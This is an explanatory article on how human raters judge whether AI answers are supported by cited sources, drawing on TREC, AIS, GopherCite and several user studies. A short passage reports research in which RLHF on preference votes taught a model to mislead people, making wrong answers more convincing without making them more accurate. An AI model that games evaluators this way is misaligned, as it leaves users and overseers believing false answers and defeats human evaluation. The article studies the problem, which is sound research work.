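# Giving raters source documents to judge whether AI statements are supported

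## What a support judgment asks of a rater

A support judgment is a person's decision on whether a text backs up a statement. Researchers and companies collect these judgments to evaluate AI systems that answer questions in prose with references. A *rater*, who labels AI output under written instructions and usually for pay, makes the judgment. The rater reads a *statement*, which can be a whole answer, a sentence or a single claim inside a sentence, and a *source*, which is the document, passage or table that should back it up. The rater then reports whether the source supports the statement. The judgment doesn't cover whether the statement is true or how good the answer it came from is.

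### Good, true and supported

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) works through a short conversation about George Harrison, the Beatles' guitarist. A user asks for his first solo album, and the system names *Wonderwall Music*, released in November 1968. The user then asks how old Harrison was at the time, and the system answers that he was 25. Suppose the system cites a Wikipedia paragraph that gives Harrison's date of birth (25 February 1943) and the month of the album's release.

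That answer is good because it is brief and deals with what the user asked. It is also true, and the source supports it, although the rater has to subtract one date from the other to see that.

A rater can reach different verdicts on whether an answer is supported, true and good. If the system instead cites a page with the album's release month and track list but no date of birth, the answer is as good and as true as before, but the source does not support it. If the system relies on a fan page that misprints the birth year as 1940, and answers that Harrison was 28, the source supports the statement even though it is false. A correctly cited sentence about the release month would be true and supported, but no use to someone who had asked about Harrison's age.

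Published evaluations include similar cases, such as one from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluation campaigns for which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) provides the human raters. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) shows an AI-written sentence about COVID-19 disrupting sports training and sponsorship, paired with a document about college scholarships, racial integration and business in sport. The label is "No Support", and it would be the same even if the sentence were true.

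*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) includes an answer that said Taylor Swift's relationship with John Mayer inspired her song "Dear John". In the cited passage, a journalist writes that the song was about the break-up and adds that Swift refuses to admit it. The human rater and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model acting as an automatic judge, both chose "Full Support". Neither had to check whether the claim was true, because the task was to judge whether the passage supported it.

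Systems of this kind usually begin with *retrieval*, a search that pulls documents from the web or a fixed collection, and then write an answer from the results. Adding a citation to that answer is easier than achieving *attribution*, which Rashkin and colleagues define as the accurate use of source documents to support generated text, because a system can attach a citation to any sentence. Raters test attribution when they open the cited page. Under Rashkin and colleagues' framework, Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), raters judge whether one could fairly put "According to the source" in front of a statement, not whether the statement is true. Other measures cover the reliability of the source and the fluency of the writing. The organisers of TREC 2025 similarly used separate assessments for the relevance of the retrieved documents, the completeness of the answer and the support for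 each sentence.

The wording of the instructions can easily blur this separation. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, trained GopherCite, a DeepMind model that answers questions and quotes a document as evidence. They asked raters whether each answer was a plausible reply, whether the quotation supported it, and which of two answers they preferred. But they also told raters to mark an answer as unsupported if they knew it was false. Under that rule, a Beatles fan and a rater who had never heard of Harrison would label the fan-page example differently, even though both had the same source.

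Even with that instruction, GopherCite's answers did well on plausibility and support but rarely counted as truthful on TruthfulQA, an adversarial set of questions. Menick and colleagues attribute this to the notion of support, which does not distinguish well between what is true and what someone has written in a document, possibly about a fictional world.

### Asking raters to find errors

A simpler procedure is to ask raters whether an answer contains factual errors and leave the checking to them. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested how far raters' error reports depend on tone. Language models wrote summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under hidden instructions, including one to be cautious and uncertain and another to be authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers marked 1,500 outputs for seven kinds of error, and the authors checked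 300 examples themselves to estimate the true rates. The table gives the share of outputs in which each group found a factual error.

| Tone requested | Crowdworkers | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious, uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative, persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported far fewer factual errors than the authors did under every instruction, and an assertive tone widened the gap. The crowdworkers reported about half as many errors in the assertive outputs as in the baseline outputs, while the authors found slightly more in the assertive ones.

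Each percentage in the authors' column rests on only about 60 outputs, because their 300 examples covered five instruction settings. The difference between 20.3% and 24.6% therefore comes to two or three errors. Hosking and colleagues also concede that their own ratings are not strictly unbiased, and they note that the cautious outputs tended to be shorter, with fewer facts to get wrong. Still, the overall shortfall in the crowdworkers' reports is much too large for small samples to explain. The fall in the crowdworkers' figure from 7.1% to 2.2% is also fairly solid, since it rests on several hundred outputs per setting.

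These crowdworkers were instructed to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but the task paid £0.60 for a pair of responses. If the median pay of just over £13 an hour across the experiments held for this task, a typical worker spent less than three minutes checking two responses for seven kinds of error, which would have made it hard to look up every fact.

For some items they also had a source. Summary requests included the whole article and product description requests included the product's specification, but how-to questions came with no evidence. One of the seven questions, whether the response misrepresented or changed information from the request, was close to a support judgment. The crowdworkers reported that error in 5.0% of baseline outputs and 2.6% of assertive ones, while the authors reported it in 15.2% and 19.3%. Having the source evidently did not stop people from missing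 errors, although these figures pool all three kinds of task.

An overall quality score can't replace a support judgment. In the same study, ratings of assertiveness and quality correlated at 0.68, and in a companion experiment, a factual error lowered the quality score much less than a refusal to answer did.

The models included Llama 2 13B and Falcon 40B, which current systems have long overtaken, so nobody should apply the error rates to today's answers. The effect of tone on readers, however, has reappeared in newer work. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, gave each of 800 crowdworkers one AI explanation of a moral judgment about an image and a short text, and asked whether the reasoning contained an error. Participants flagged an error 50.4% of the time when the wording was hedged, 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. These figures appear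 to combine flawed and sound explanations, since participants flagged about 58% of the flawed ones on average, so part of the drop may be a drop in false alarms. Tone made a difference even though participants had the image and text to check against, so it isn't safe to assume that evidence on the screen cancels the effect. But judging moral reasoning about pictures is quite different from checking a factual claim against a document.

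The puzzle experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Participants read a worker's reply to an instruction to place a piece, then rated how likely the placement was to be correct. Their mean rating was 77.6 out of 100 after a generic reply and 56.1 after a hedged one. The hedged replies also helped participants tell correct placements from incorrect ones, but an exploratory "self-hedged" condition did not produce the same gain.

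In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) had 304 people judge claims and opinions before and after reading an AI response. Beliefs changed most after detailed responses in a moderately confident tone. Highly confident responses also changed how strongly people held their beliefs, but led fewer of them to change sides.

### How the practice grew

Researchers were checking statements against documents before chatbots cited sources. In claim verification datasets such as FEVER, which Thorne and colleagues published in 2018, systems had to find evidence for a claim and classify how the evidence bore on it. By 2021 Rashkin and colleagues wanted to check model-generated text, but they found that human evaluations varied from paper to paper and lacked detailed, reusable instructions. They proposed AIS as a common procedure and tried it on conversational answers,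 summaries and descriptions of tables. A year later Menick and colleagues used support judgments to train a model, GopherCite, as well as to test it. They had GopherCite quote its evidence word for word so that raters could check it faster.

Researchers also began auditing commercial AI search engines in 2023, starting with Liu and colleagues, who used crowdsourced raters. The TREC organisers adopted a similar scheme on a larger scale, with grades of full, partial and no support. In 2024 their raters made almost 11,000 judgments on 45 submissions and 36 topics. For 22 of the topics, the raters did not see an AI model's label first. They made 6,742 judgments on those topics: 2,752 of full support, 1,652 of partial support and 2,338 of no support. The 2025 campaign kept the grades but replaced short queries with requests several sentences long.

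Some recent audits use AI models for most of the labelling and people to check the models. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two annotators each labelled about a hundred claims, and Gemini 3 Flash agreed with one on 90.2% of claims and with the other on 95.0%.

### Raters, voters and users

Raters in these studies do quite different tasks, and a result from one task can't be assumed to hold for another.

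Trained raters label support by answering a narrow question with a source in front of them. NIST trained every TREC rater before the work began. Menick and colleagues recruited contractors on a public platform and kept those who agreed with the researchers on at least 85% of a test set. That test covered which answer the contractor preferred, so it tested their taste as much as their reading of evidence.

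Voters choose the better of two answers on whatever grounds they like, as visitors do on Chatbot Arena, a public website that shows two models' answers side by side. Paid raters sometimes do the same job, as they did for GopherCite, and Menick and colleagues report that those preferences often followed an answer's structure more than its content. Two of their comparison systems ranked differently depending on whether raters judged support or preference. Raters found the first system, which paired a machine-written answer with a retrieved passage, plausible and supported 58.3% of the time, compared with 51.3% for the second, which paired the correct human answer with an automatically chosen sentence. But when raters compared each system with a human answer and human-chosen evidence, they preferred the first 27.7% of the time and the second 34.5%. The margins of error overlap, so the reversal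 could be chance, but we would expect it if people reward a good answer more than a good source.

Votes matter beyond leaderboards because developers train models on them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a model with a reward based on Chatbot Arena, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge its answers. On a question-answering task, the training made the model more convincing but no more accurate, and the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1%.

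Users can report their trust or show something like it in what they believe afterwards, though researchers usually study paid participants instead. Park and colleagues asked participants whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments, and the answers closely tracked agreement with the AI's verdict (a correlation of 0.82). Confident wording did not change reported trust, but it reduced the number of errors people flagged, so trust ratings alone would not have shown that people were checking less.

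The crowdworkers in the assertiveness study do not fit any of these descriptions exactly. Like trained raters, they followed written instructions, and they had material to check summaries and product descriptions against. But the question about factual errors was about truth, regardless of that material, and only the question about misrepresenting the request resembled a support judgment. The crowdworkers under-reported both kinds of error while answering several other questions about each response, so the study does not show how trained raters would have done with a chosen document and a single question about support.

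## Decide whether supplying sources will help raters find errors

A rater cannot judge support without a source, so the decision about sources comes before labelling starts. Supplying sources takes more work than asking raters whether each statement is true, because someone has to find each source and the rater has to read it.

Supplying a source should also make the rater's job easier, because the rater compares two texts instead of recalling a fact. This advantage disappears if the source lacks the fact needed to check the statement. It may shrink if the rater has to search a long article, the source is too technical to follow, or whoever chose the text kept only what supports the AI's answer.

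Researchers have tested most of these possibilities on crowdworkers and on paid participants standing in for ordinary users. None of the experiments below used raters trained to label support. In most, participants judged whether a claim or answer was correct, so the results measure how well evidence helps people find errors rather than how accurately people judge support.

### Evidence against no evidence

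Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, recruited 80 crowdworkers through Prolific. Each worker judged 20 claims, half of them true and half false. The claims came from a dataset whose writers used Wikipedia to invent claims that would fool people, and verifying each claim took at least two Wikipedia sentences. Sixteen workers saw only the claims and got 59% right. Another sixteen also saw the ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search model ranked most relevant, and got 73% right. Guessing would get 50% right, so the paragraphs raised the workers' margin over chance from 9 percentage points to 23.

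The workers with paragraphs had about 1,900 words to read and spent 2.53 minutes on each claim. Si and colleagues don't report accuracy on true and false claims separately, so the gain could come from catching more false claims, accepting more true ones, or both.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) looked at right and wrong answers separately in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They asked 308 US adults on Prolific to answer eight trivia questions each, such as "Do more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil?" Every question had two possible answers, and fewer than half of a pilot group had picked the correct one. Participants saw an answer from a made-up AI system called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Some of its answers came with three links to web pages, some with an explanation, some with both and some with neither. Participants could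 open the links, but the researchers told them not to search for themselves.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Accuracy, AI right | Accuracy, AI wrong | Minutes, AI right | Minutes, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 1.05 | 0.89 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 1.24 | 1.39 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 1.30 | 1.44 |

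When the AI's answer was wrong, sources on their own raised participants' accuracy by ten points, and participants took half a minute longer. The gain on right answers was smaller, and Kim and colleagues don't list it among their significant effects. Even with sources, participants agreed with more than two thirds of the wrong answers.

One reason is that participants mostly didn't open the links. They opened at least one in about a quarter of the cases where they could, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. When the AI was wrong, participants who opened a link got 37.0% of the questions right, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. Careful people may click more, so the links may not explain the whole gap. Still, 37% is low, given that the linked pages were relevant and generally accurate. Participants had to find the fact on a full web page, and some presumably gave up.

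This experiment therefore measures the effect of offering sources more than the effect of reading them. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) draws a similar distinction in its literature review. It cites research in which people often ignored sources they had to click through to, and other research in which they engaged more with evidence built into the page, for instance under a dropdown.

### Evidence against the rater's own search

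Few projects forbid raters to search, so comparing supplied evidence with memory alone overstates the benefit of supplying it. In *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021) had liberal and conservative crowdworkers judge 374 news-like articles. Some did no research, some searched for evidence, and some reviewed links that the searchers had found. Partisan disagreement fell in both groups that looked at evidence, so raters can get some of the benefit of searching by reading evidence that someone else found.

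A poorly matched passage may add nothing to a search, however. Fan, Piktus and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Fact Checking Briefs*, gave workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork marketplace, 500 claims that professional fact-checkers had already rated. The workers chose true, false or in between, and Fan and colleagues scored them against the professionals. Everyone had a search bar that blocked known fact-checking sites. Some workers also read a "brief" first, in one of three forms:

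- a single Wikipedia passage of up to 500 tokens (a few hundred words);
- the opening paragraphs of the Wikipedia pages for the people and things in the claim;
- about three questions that broke the claim into parts, with answers from the web.

Workers who read the Wikipedia passage were no more accurate than workers with only the search bar. Both of the other briefs helped, and the questions and answers helped most, raising accuracy by 10%. Briefs also cut the average time from 8.8 minutes to around 7. Fan and colleagues repeated the test on 100 claims with volunteer graduate students, leaving out the Wikipedia briefs. The students were more accurate to begin with and spent about twice as long on each claim. Questions and answers raised their accuracy by 4% and cut their time by about 20%. Neither group's results are broken down by whether the claims were true or false.

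The problem with the passages can be seen in the one for the claim that the University of Wisconsin-Madison had basically invented Social Security. As Fan and colleagues print it, the passage describes a rival pension plan from 1933 and early arguments about funding, but doesn't mention Wisconsin. The question-and-answer brief names the Wisconsin political scientists who developed the 1934 proposal.

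However, the best briefs had an advantage that an evaluator usually can't reproduce. The crowdworkers who wrote the questions in those briefs had already read the professionals' fact-check, so they knew which facts would settle the claim. No such fact-check exists for a new AI answer. Briefs that a model generated from the claim alone also outperformed the search bar, but by less.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested a setting closer to modern AI evaluation. Prolific workers, screened for general competence but not for skill at checking facts, rated the accuracy of sentences from Gemini, Google's chatbot. All of them could search the web, and some also saw search results and word-for-word quotations that an AI fact-checker had collected. On 280 sentences where the fact-checker had low confidence in its verdict, the quotations and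 search results raised the workers' accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%.

Workers never saw the verdict in that condition, but Jain and colleagues split the results by whether it was right. When it was right, the evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, accuracy rose from 61.5% to 64.0%, which could easily be chance. Search results without the quotations made no reliable difference in either case. Workers got through about 14 sentences an hour across all the conditions, but Jain and colleagues don't break the time down by type of help.

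The evidence for the four-point overall gain is weaker than it looks. Jain and colleagues tested nine forms of help, and only this one significantly improved overall accuracy, with a p-value of 0.023. A strict correction for nine comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.006.

The gain also disappeared with practice. In a later round with the same pool of workers, unassisted accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the quotations no longer helped on the difficult ones. This matters for anyone who plans to train raters, because trained raters are probably more like practised workers than newcomers. The practised workers had learned to find evidence for themselves, so the result doesn't show that experienced raters can do without it.

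The same paper reports a larger gain, which may also partly reflect practice. When Jain and colleagues took the majority verdict of several workers on each of the 280 difficult sentences, accuracy was 71.3% without help and 84.5% with quotations. But they collected the ratings with quotations later, from a pool that included workers from the earlier rounds.

### A few passages against the whole document

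Once someone has found the right document, the rater can read all of it or only the parts that seem relevant. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared the two with 162 US participants on Prolific. The study used three articles about endangered animals, written for general readers, and 15 answers that an AI model had extracted from them, such as where a study took place or what it found. The researchers replaced some answers with plausible false ones, so that on average 30% of the answers participants saw were wrong. One group had the whole article, a second had the three paragraphs that shared the most vocabulary with the answer, and a third had an AI-written explanation of the answer.

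| Material shown | Seconds per correct judgment | Overall accuracy | Right answers accepted (estimate) | Wrong answers caught (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 91% | 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 84% | 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 98% | 40% |

The last two columns are calculated from figures that Irons and colleagues report. If A is overall accuracy, P the share of answers that participants accepted and w the share of all answers that were wrong, then the proportion of wrong answers caught is ½ + (A − P) / (2w). Participants accepted 71.5% of answers with the whole article, 64.7% with three paragraphs and 86.5% with the explanation. The estimates assume that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong in every group.

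Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, but the kinds of mistakes people made differed greatly. Readers of the three paragraphs were quicker than readers of the article and apparently caught a few more wrong answers, but they also rejected significantly more right ones. These extra rejections were concentrated in answers that listed or summarised several points, where three paragraphs might not cover everything. Irons and colleagues speculate that participants who couldn't fully confirm an answer preferred to reject it.

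A support rater who rejected the answer would be following instructions, since the paragraphs don't support all of it. But the fault would be in the choice of paragraphs, so anyone who counted the rejection as an error in the AI's answer would be mistaken.

These figures describe people who looked at the evidence, because Irons and colleagues dropped responses from participants who had seldom opened it. Kim and colleagues kept all participants.

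Extracts help more when time is short. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 194 Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a reading test answered questions about stories of around 5,000 words. They chose between a correct and an incorrect answer and had 90 seconds with the text. Some also saw one to three short extracts for each answer, which hired writers had picked to make that answer look right.

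Snippets raised accuracy in all three reported groups of questions, from 68.0% to 73.3%, from 70.2% to 74.0%, and from 62.5% to 72.3%. They also cut the median time from 69 to 54 seconds. Workers benefited even though half of the snippets were arguments for the wrong answer. Every question had one correct and one incorrect option, so accuracy can't be measured separately for true and false statements.

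*HoT* (2025) reports a similar time saving. Users checked AI answers to arithmetic and reading questions faster when the supporting facts were highlighted in the answers. The paper also cites earlier research in which poor highlights made people less accurate.

### Passages against AI explanations

An AI-written explanation is quicker to read than a set of passages, and it often leads to the same overall accuracy. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, workers who saw a ChatGPT explanation judged 74% of claims correctly and spent 1.01 minutes on each, while workers who saw Wikipedia paragraphs judged 73% correctly and took two and a half times as long. The advantage of explanations is less clear when the claims ChatGPT got right (78% of them) are separated from those it got wrong.

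| Material shown | Accuracy, ChatGPT right | Accuracy, ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |

Workers given a wrong explanation did worse than workers given nothing. These cases matter most when looking for errors, and an explanation from a model with the same blind spots as the system under test would presumably fail on the very errors raters need to find.

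The ChatGPT model in this experiment dates from 2023. A current model would be wrong less often, which would raise the average, but people in newer experiments still follow wrong explanations. Irons and colleagues found that participants who saw an explanation caught only about 40% of the wrong answers. Their test was harsh because the prompt asked the model to justify each answer whether or not it was right. In the study by Jain and colleagues, workers who saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict along with its evidence were 84% to 86% accurate when the verdict was right, but significantly less accurate than unassisted workers when it was wrong. With practised workers, showing the reasoning, verdict and confidence score lowered overall accuracy.

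Putting the passages next to the explanation doesn't reliably solve the problem. Workers who had both took 2.7 minutes a claim and got 43% right when ChatGPT was wrong, between the scores for explanations alone and passages alone. Si and colleagues found no significant benefit from the combination, but with 16 people in each condition, they could easily have missed a modest one. Weighting the scores for when ChatGPT was right and when it was wrong by how often each happened gives an overall accuracy of about 77% with both, four points above passages alone.

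Giving people arguments for and against each claim doesn't clearly help either. These arguments made people rely less on ChatGPT when it was wrong, but they worked no better than source paragraphs and lost much of their benefit when ChatGPT was right.

The debate experiments by Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, which used arguments written by people, had the same result. When the Mechanical Turk workers in the single-turn study saw a written argument for each option as well as the snippets, their accuracy was 71.7%, 71.2% and 67.7% in the three groups of questions, slightly lower each time than with snippets alone. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used the best 16 of 32 judges hired through the freelancing site Upwork and allowed them up to five minutes per judgment. They got 74.8% right with the passage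 and snippets, 72.8% when they also had arguments, and 72.2% when they had counter-arguments as well. None of the differences was significant.

Snippets helped judges in the earlier experiment, so every judge in the two-turn experiment had them. The arguments that accompanied them did not help, although the titles of the two papers could suggest that the evidence failed.

### Where evidence fails

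The best-documented reason that sources fail to help raters is that they lack a needed fact. In the Wikipedia experiment, the ten paragraphs contained every sentence needed to settle the claim in 81.5% of cases. Si and colleagues report that accuracy was much lower in the rest. One worker had to judge the false claim that the Bee Gees went on tour eleven times. The articles mentioned a couple of tours and a lot of songs, and the worker guessed that the claim was true. The passages about Social Security and the three paragraphs about endangered animals also lacked needed facts, but the result there was no gain in accuracy or too many rejections.

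Longer documents mainly slow raters down. Irons and colleagues' participants were slowest with the whole article but slightly more accurate overall, so a long document doesn't necessarily make judgments worse if people have time to read it. Workers who had only 90 seconds for a 5,000-word story did noticeably worse without snippets.

None of these experiments compared technical sources with plain ones. Irons and colleagues deliberately chose articles that non-experts could follow, and the other materials were mainly encyclopaedia text, trivia, political claims and fiction. A crowdworker would probably struggle with a clinical trial report, but these experiments didn't measure how much.

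One-sided evidence pulls people towards the answer it supports, though genuine passages seem to mislead them less than explanations do. In the single-turn debate study, each extra snippet for an option raised the share of workers who chose it by 2.8 points. *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (2020) tested more than 500 people, using a retrieved paragraph, a retrieved sentence or a human-written summary as evidence for an AI answer. The evidence helped them overall but could mislead them into accepting wrong answers. However, neither the Wikipedia paragraphs nor the quotations from Jain and colleagues' fact-checker lowered accuracy where the AI was wrong. A passage retrieved to support a wrong answer may still contain the fact that refutes it, which an explanation may leave out.

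Supplying evidence can also lead raters to do less checking of their own. About 45% of the crowdworkers given Fan and colleagues' best briefs never used the search bar, and accuracy was lower without it.

### When a source is worth its cost

The figures from Kim and colleagues allow a rough calculation for 100 answers, half of them wrong. Without sources, participants would spend 97 minutes, catch about 11 of the wrong answers and reject about 16 of the right ones. With sources, they would spend 132 minutes, catch about 16 wrong answers and reject about 13 right ones. The time per error caught falls slightly, from 8.9 minutes to 8.3, even though most participants ignored the links. This excludes the time needed to find the sources, which could cancel the saving if a person has to find them by hand.

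It makes sense to supply a source when raters can't judge the statement from their own knowledge and someone can find a text that covers every part of it. The text should appear on the screen without an AI verdict or explanation beside it. If the only available passage covers just part of the statement, raters need the whole document or permission to search, and a rejection based only on that passage shouldn't count as an error in the answer. Supplied evidence may not improve accuracy for raters who already search well, and then it is worth paying for only if it saves them time.

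A team that can't tell which case applies should try both methods on statements it already knows to be correct or wrong, and compare how many errors raters catch, how many correct statements they reject and how many minutes they spend. It would need around 300 independent judgments of wrong statements under each method to detect a ten-point improvement like the one on Theta's wrong answers.

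## Choose the source text the rater will see

Teams that give raters a source usually start with the document the AI system cited. They could also search for a document after the system has answered, or use a passage already known to contain the answer. A "not supported" verdict means something different in each case.

### Where the source comes from

To test a system's citations, raters need the documents it cited, whether or not it searched for them before writing. *Attribute or Abstain* (2024) describes a design for questions about one long document in which the model writes its answer and picks out the evidence in a single step. A model can also cite pages without reading them, as in one *ExpertQA* (2023) setup where GPT-4 had to produce the web addresses of its sources from memory.

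If the cited document doesn't support the statement, the citation is bad, but the statement may still be true. Muller, Wieting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Modeling Attribution for Cross-Lingual Question Answering*, found many such cases when they tested CORA, a system that answers questions in several languages from Wikipedia passages. CORA doesn't choose a citation, so raters checked each passage it had used. Depending on the language, they found no supporting passage for 7% to 47% of the answers that exactly matched the reference answer. For example, one question asked for the mother tongue of the Marma people, and CORA answered "Burmese", which matched the reference answer. But the passage printed with this example describes the history of the Burmese language and doesn't mention the Marma.

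Searching for a source after the system has answered tests whether one exists, not whether the system cited one. *Attributed Question Answering* (2022) combines the question and answer into a single query, then picks the highest-scoring passage that contains the answer. A general passage about Burmese could easily pass that filter. If the rater rejects the passage, we can't tell whether the search missed a better one or no source exists. If the rater accepts it, the system's own citations may still be bad. The result also depends on which collection is searched. *ExpertQA* used both a large fixed snapshot of the web and Google results, and a statement could fail against one and pass against the other.

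When a passage known to hold the answer contradicts a statement, that is the clearest evidence that the statement is false. A passage that leaves out a detail doesn't show that the detail is wrong, so raters need separate labels for statements the passage contradicts and statements it doesn't address. Some questions also have more than one defensible answer. For example, CORA's answer that the liver is the largest organ differed from the reference answer, but a retrieved passage supported it. Passages known to hold the answer are available only for questions that someone has already answered, so raters can't use them for most real user queries.

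The cited document may itself have been written by an AI model. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (Cochran, 2026) compared two systems that answered the same 13 questions about 24 research papers. One searched the papers and cited extracts from them, while the other browsed a wiki that Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, had compiled from the papers. A rater who checks a claim against the wiki would also need the original paper to tell whether the wiki reports it correctly. Cochran didn't test the wiki's accuracy.

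### How much of the document to show

Raters can work from a whole page, but reading it takes time, as the experiment with articles about endangered animals showed. The TREC organisers used passages of ten sentences, typically 500 to 1,000 characters, with the page title attached. A new passage starts every five sentences, so a fact at the edge of one passage usually falls near the middle of another. The overlap gives systems a better passage to cite, but it doesn't help the rater when a system cites the wrong one.

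Another option is to show a longer text with the relevant sentences marked. In *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to find those sentences. Users who saw its selections checked AI answers faster and more accurately. They also cite a 2024 user study by Slobodkin and colleagues, in which such models reduced the work of fact-checking by up to half.

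However, the marked sentences shouldn't replace the text around them. The small model found 96.2% of the supporting sentences on questions that one article could answer, but only 69.4% on questions that required evidence from several places. A rater who saw only its selections would often lack part of the evidence.

Cochran's comparison shows how much damage cutting a source text short can do. Cochran preregistered the main analysis, putting its predictions and decision rules on public record before any scoring. An analysis added later split the answers into single claims and had GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, judge each claim against the passages cited for it. By mistake, the script gave the model only the first 1,500 characters of each passage.

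The search-based system cited extracts of about 2,500 characters, and the cut affected 128 of its 132 cited claims. The wiki-based system cited excerpts of about 430 characters, and the cut affected none of its 241 cited claims. The table shows the share of each system's cited claims that the scorer marked as supported or unsupported. Most of the rest were partly supported.

| What the scorer saw | Search: supported | Search: unsupported | Wiki: supported | Wiki: unsupported |
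|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut passages, first run | 18.9% | 34.1% | 40.2% | 6.2% |
| Cut passages, repeated | 22.7% | 36.4% | – | – |
| Full passages | 53.8% | 12.1% | 41.5% | 7.1% |

The wiki columns barely change because the scorer had complete wiki excerpts in both runs. With cut search passages, the wiki-based system appeared to have about twice the search-based system's rate of supported claims. With full passages, the search-based system had the higher rate, and Cochran withdrew the conclusions based on the first run.

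The error was discovered when two people who were not authors labelled 100 of the claims, 50 from each system. They saw the full passages, while the automated scorer had received the cut text. In its first run, the scorer marked 14 claims from the search-based system as unsupported that both annotators called supported. For 13 of these, some of the claim's key terms appeared only after character 1,500. When the scorer received the full passages, it marked ten of the 14 as supported and four as partly supported.

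This doesn't measure how people perform with shortened sources, though a human rater who saw only the first 1,500 characters would lack the same key terms.

Repeating the scoring wouldn't have exposed the problem. A second run with the same cut changed only 19 of the 132 verdicts on the search-based system, because the scorer judged the same incomplete evidence consistently. Removing the cut changed 57. A simple precaution is to record how many characters each source contains and how many the rater or model receives. If the limit shortens one system's sources more often than another's, the comparison is unfair even when every label is correct for the text shown.

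### The first citation or all of them

In 2024, TREC allowed systems to cite up to 20 passages for each sentence. A rater who read all 20 would have to read between 10,000 and 20,000 characters to judge one sentence. The organisers could check every citation on a few topics or fewer citations on more topics. They chose more topics, so the raters and GPT-4o judged only the first passage cited for each sentence. In 2025, they again judged only one document per sentence, either the first or the highest-ranked.

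Thakur and colleagues reproduce part of an answer about Taylor Swift in which four sentences have citations, ten in total. The rule reduces the number of judgments for that part from ten to four.

It also shows how the rule can understate a sentence's support. One sentence states that John Mayer was 11 years older than Swift, that his reputation as a playboy strained the relationship and that she felt taken advantage of. The first cited passage, as printed, covers his age and reputation but not her feelings, and both the human rater and GPT-4o chose "Partial Support". Under the rule, neither judged the sentence's two other citations. If either of those covers her feelings, the citations together fully support the sentence and the label is too low.

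The rule can also make a system look better than it is. A system could add 19 irrelevant citations to one good one without penalty, although a user who opened them would waste a lot of time.

Results from Muller and colleagues suggest how much support raters can miss when they see only one passage. Averaged over five languages, the passage that CORA's search ranked highest supported 25.8% of answers, while at least one of the passages CORA used supported 41.3%. For Japanese, the figures were 11.8% and 37.3%. CORA's search ranked the passages before it wrote its answer, so the rankings are probably a worse guide to support than a system's own first citation, and TREC may have missed less support. But raters judged each passage separately, so even the higher figures leave out answers that need two passages together.

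Showing all the cited passages at once would catch those answers, but the passages may disagree. Cochran's scorer received every passage cited for a claim. One claim was that samples an AI model had memorised showed *smaller* "feature drift". One cited passage reported smaller drift and another reported stronger drift, and the scorer marked the claim as contradicted. If it had judged only the first citation, the verdict could have depended on the order of the citations. Raters who see several sources therefore need a rule for conflicts. Thakur and colleagues also tried giving GPT-4o several passages at once and thought it did better with one, but this was an informal observation about a model and may not hold for people.

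A compromise that takes less work is to have raters judge the first citation and open the others only if it doesn't fully support the sentence. When TREC raters judged without seeing an AI label, they gave full support 41% of the time, so at most 59% of the sentences would have needed a second look. This approach would find support spread over several passages, but an evaluator who also wants to catch irrelevant citations would have to check a sample of the later ones.

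TREC's rule is a reasonable way to spend a limited budget when the aim is to rank many systems. It is less suitable for deciding whether a particular sentence has adequate support, because the missing evidence may be in the next citation.

### Live links, saved copies and missing pages

In TREC, systems must cite passages from a stored collection of about 113.5 million, so raters read the same text that was available to the system. For a system that searches the live web, the evaluator has to save each page when the system answers, along with its address and the date, because the page may change later. If the system's logs show which extract the model received, the evaluator should save that too.

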